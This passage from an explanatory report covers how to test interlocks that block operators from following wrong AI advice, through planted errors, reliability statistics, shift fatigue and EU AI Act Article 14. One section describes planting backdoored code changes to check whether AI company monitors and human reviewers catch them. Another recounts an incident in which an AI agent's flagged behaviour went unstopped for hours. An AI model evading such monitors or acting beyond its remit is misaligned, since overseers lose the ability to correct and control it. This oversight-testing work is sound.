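The team in the example would see only ten dangerous recommendations a year, and might not recognise all of them. Testers can get more data by planting wrong advice, as Microsoft's trial did with phishing verdicts. Drone crews should face planted target errors only in a simulator. In a security operations centre, testers can put false verdicts among the real alerts, as long as the software records the analyst's response without carrying it out. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted cases and be able to withdraw them if a real attack begins.

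Airports have long experience of such tests. Their X-ray machines can project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags, then record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They also compared the results with those of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

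Officers who noticed more planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items, so results on the planted images are useful. But officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, which suggests that the planted ones were easier to spot. Some looked artificial, and Buser and colleagues report that officers in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) judged about a third of such images unrealistic. A planted security alert could similarly give itself away through an unfamiliar server name or an odd timestamp.

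Planted errors also make operators encounter problems more often. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and at this airport about 3% of bags contained a planted threat, far more than contained a real threat. Frequent tests may therefore keep operators alert, but their catch rate will probably fall if the tests stop.

#### How many tests each person needs

A few planted errors say little about an individual, because one person may happen to get easy cases. Psychologists describe this problem with a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a version *k* times as long has reliability

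*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport data well. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. 200 images would give 0.82 by the formula, and 400 would give 0.90. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining.

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because most officers were catching nearly everything by the end. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. Testers should replace the easiest cases when this happens.

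An analyst who gets five planted errors a month would need 20 months to reach 100. Most teams should therefore pool their analysts' results to judge the interlock, and not use them to rank individuals.

#### Testing the whole chain

AI companies face a similar problem in checking the work of their own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the two layers together, so it avoids the mistake of assuming that they miss different errors.

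Pistillo and colleagues point out that clinical laboratories in the United States must already process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Outside testers have planted failures to test two AI companies' automatic monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They also warn that planted tests probably overstate how often people catch real failures, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

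A test should include unusual recommendations that are right, because otherwise an interlock that is triggered by every recommendation would get a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight, similarly counts both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

### Comparing operators with and without the interlock

Before putting an interlock into use, a team can run it silently and record when it would have fired. The team can use these records to estimate *d* and *f* without disrupting anyone's work. A silent run cannot show whether operators would obey the interlock or become less careful because of it, so the team also needs to compare operators who have the interlock with similar operators who do not.

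Testers should assign operators to the groups at random and keep them there for several weeks, since habits may carry over if people switch every day. For irreversible actions, testers should run the comparison in a simulator, where the group without the interlock can do no real damage.

The software should record each action the operator attempts and whether it takes effect. Operators might attempt more wrong actions than before even if the block stops them all, and only the record of attempts would show the increase.

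For the invented example, the table gives the approximate number of planted errors each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the test has to detect | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|
| A strong block that cuts wrong actions from 50% to 5% | 15 |
| Relaxed operators whose wrong attempts rise from 50% to 80% | 40 |
| A weak prompt that cuts wrong actions from 50% to 36.5% | 210 |

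These figures apply when planted errors are independent. If each operator sees several, the test needs more planted errors in total, because one person's responses tend to be alike.

#### Long shifts and sudden surges

A test at ten in the morning may not predict how well operators perform at five the next morning. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study of airport security officers in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. European rules limit X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

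The same operators should therefore receive planted errors both early and late in their shifts. This would separate the effect of fatigue from differences between people, which Anthropic's experiment could not do. Repeating the test after six months would show whether operators have stopped paying attention to the interlock.

Teams should also time each step of a response that depends on a person. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts can make these delays much longer. If reviewers handle 50 cases a week and an incident produces 5,000, they need almost two years to clear them at that rate. Simulating a surge would show how much faster reviewers can work in an emergency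 and how many errors they miss at that speed.

#### Recording bypasses

Every override should leave a record of who used it, when, what triggered the interlock and what reason the operator gave. Someone should later add whether the original advice was right. Without that last entry, reviewers can't tell whether operators were correcting a bad trigger or ignoring a good one.

The log should also include times when the interlock was switched off or unavailable. If an interlock catches 90% of errors while it is running but is off for a fifth of the actions it should check, it catches only 72% overall.

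### What 300 trials without a miss show

Suppose that an interlock catches all 300 planted errors in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because even an interlock that misses 1% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. Statisticians use this to set an upper limit called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no misses, there is 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about

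3/*n*

For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients so that, if none had liver problems, the researchers could conclude that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but warns that researchers must also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Interlock testers likewise have to confirm that each planted error was really wrong and that the software recorded every miss.

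#### Why this cannot measure catastrophic risk

Suppose a team will accept at most one catastrophic action per million recommendations. To demonstrate this from normal operation, the team would need about three million recommendations without a catastrophe. At 10,000 recommendations a year, that would take 300 years, during which the tool, the interlock and the staff would all change.

Planting errors seems to be a quicker way to estimate the remaining risk. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and analysts follow half of those, an interlock that misses less than 1% of the followed errors limits harmful actions to five per million recommendations. If the interlock caught every planted error in 1,500 trials, the limit would fall to one per million.

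But this calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 30% of real errors come from a fault that also stops the interlock from detecting them, and the testers did not think to plant any such errors. The interlock could pass all 1,500 trials and still let through 150 harmful actions per million recommendations, 150 times the target. CrowdStrike's tests had the same kind of gap before the 2024 outage.

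Repeated trials are also not independent if they use the same software and database. 1,500 trials may provide little more information about a fault in that database than one trial would. If the fault appears, it may simultaneously affect every operator who relies on the database, so multiplying an average error rate by the number of operators gives little indication of the chance of a systemic failure.

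Testers can look for shared faults directly by putting a false record in a copy of the database, freezing a sensor or disconnecting a data feed, then checking whether the interlock still fires. These tests can reveal a weakness, but they cannot give the probability of faults nobody has thought of. For catastrophic actions, the design therefore has to limit the damage from an unexpected failure, for example by keeping a backup that no analyst can erase. A simple takeover mechanism of the kind described in ASTM's F3269 standard has an advantage because engineers can verify much of its logic without waiting for accidents.

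### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias in law. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly
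- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 also contains a second-approval rule. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

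Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to overrule it where appropriate, but it does not require a mechanism that stops them from following bad advice. If an interlock is itself a high-risk AI system, the same requirement applies to it and might limit how absolute its blocks can be.

#### When it applies

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including some in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

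Much of remote piloting and cyber defence falls outside Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Most of its requirements also do not apply directly to civil aviation, which has its own legislation, but the European Union expects future aviation rules to take them into account.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a drone control system that protects a site's perimeter as high-risk, but excludes a tool that monitors an energy grid's network solely for cyber threats. It also excludes a system that warns grid operators of a coming outage, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That reasoning does not account for commission errors, such as an operator cutting off the wrong part of the grid in response to the warning.

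McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, says that systems that only support or inform people are generally excluded. It also says that supervising another system that performs a safety function brings a system within scope. Some AI interlocks might therefore count as high-risk even if the adviser they check does not.

#### What it leaves untested

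Article 14 of the AI Act sets no limit on how much wrong advice operators may follow, and no test for measuring it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the article requires awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it. Training about the bias prevented some of the errors in Skitka's flying task, but not all.

The duty also falls mainly on the company that provides the system, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses it. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but not how many alerts an analyst must clear in a night. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the user's separate duty to assign competent, well-supported staff should cover automation bias too. They also argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because the article requires effective oversight.

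Effectiveness is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. One bad decision cannot prove automation bias, since a careful operator might have made the same mistake. *Constitutive vs. Corrective (2026)* adds that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" for setting a threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

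Some of the requirements can be checked. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point (2026)* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot actually overturn its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment (2026)* turns Article 14 into questions for an auditor, such as how the system records overrides and whether human corrections lead to updates. A company could answer all these questions well without knowing how often its staff follow wrong advice.

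### Results that should lead to a redesign

Any of these results is a reason to change the interlock or the way people use it:

- The interlock stays silent when testers corrupt a source that it shares with the adviser. Give it an independent source.
- Operators attempt clearly more wrong actions with the interlock than without it. Show them which errors it cannot catch, and have them practise without it.
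- Operators often go ahead with an irreversible action after a justified prompt. Replace the prompt with a delay or a block.
- False interventions cost more than the harm the interlock prevents. Improve the trigger or limit it to the most damaging actions.
- Operators often override the interlock, and later checks show that they were right. Correct the trigger before making the override harder to use.
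- Operators often override it and turn out to be wrong. Give the override to someone with separate evidence, if there is time.
- Operators miss many more planted errors late in a shift. Shorten the shift, reduce the number of alerts or stop relying on a prompt at that hour.
- A second approval usually arrives after the harm would have occurred. Let the automation take a reversible step first, such as isolating the server.
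- Testers who know the trigger can easily avoid it. Add random checks or a second trigger that uses different evidence.
- The interlock misses even one planted error that could have caused a catastrophe. Find out why before running more trials, however good the average looks.
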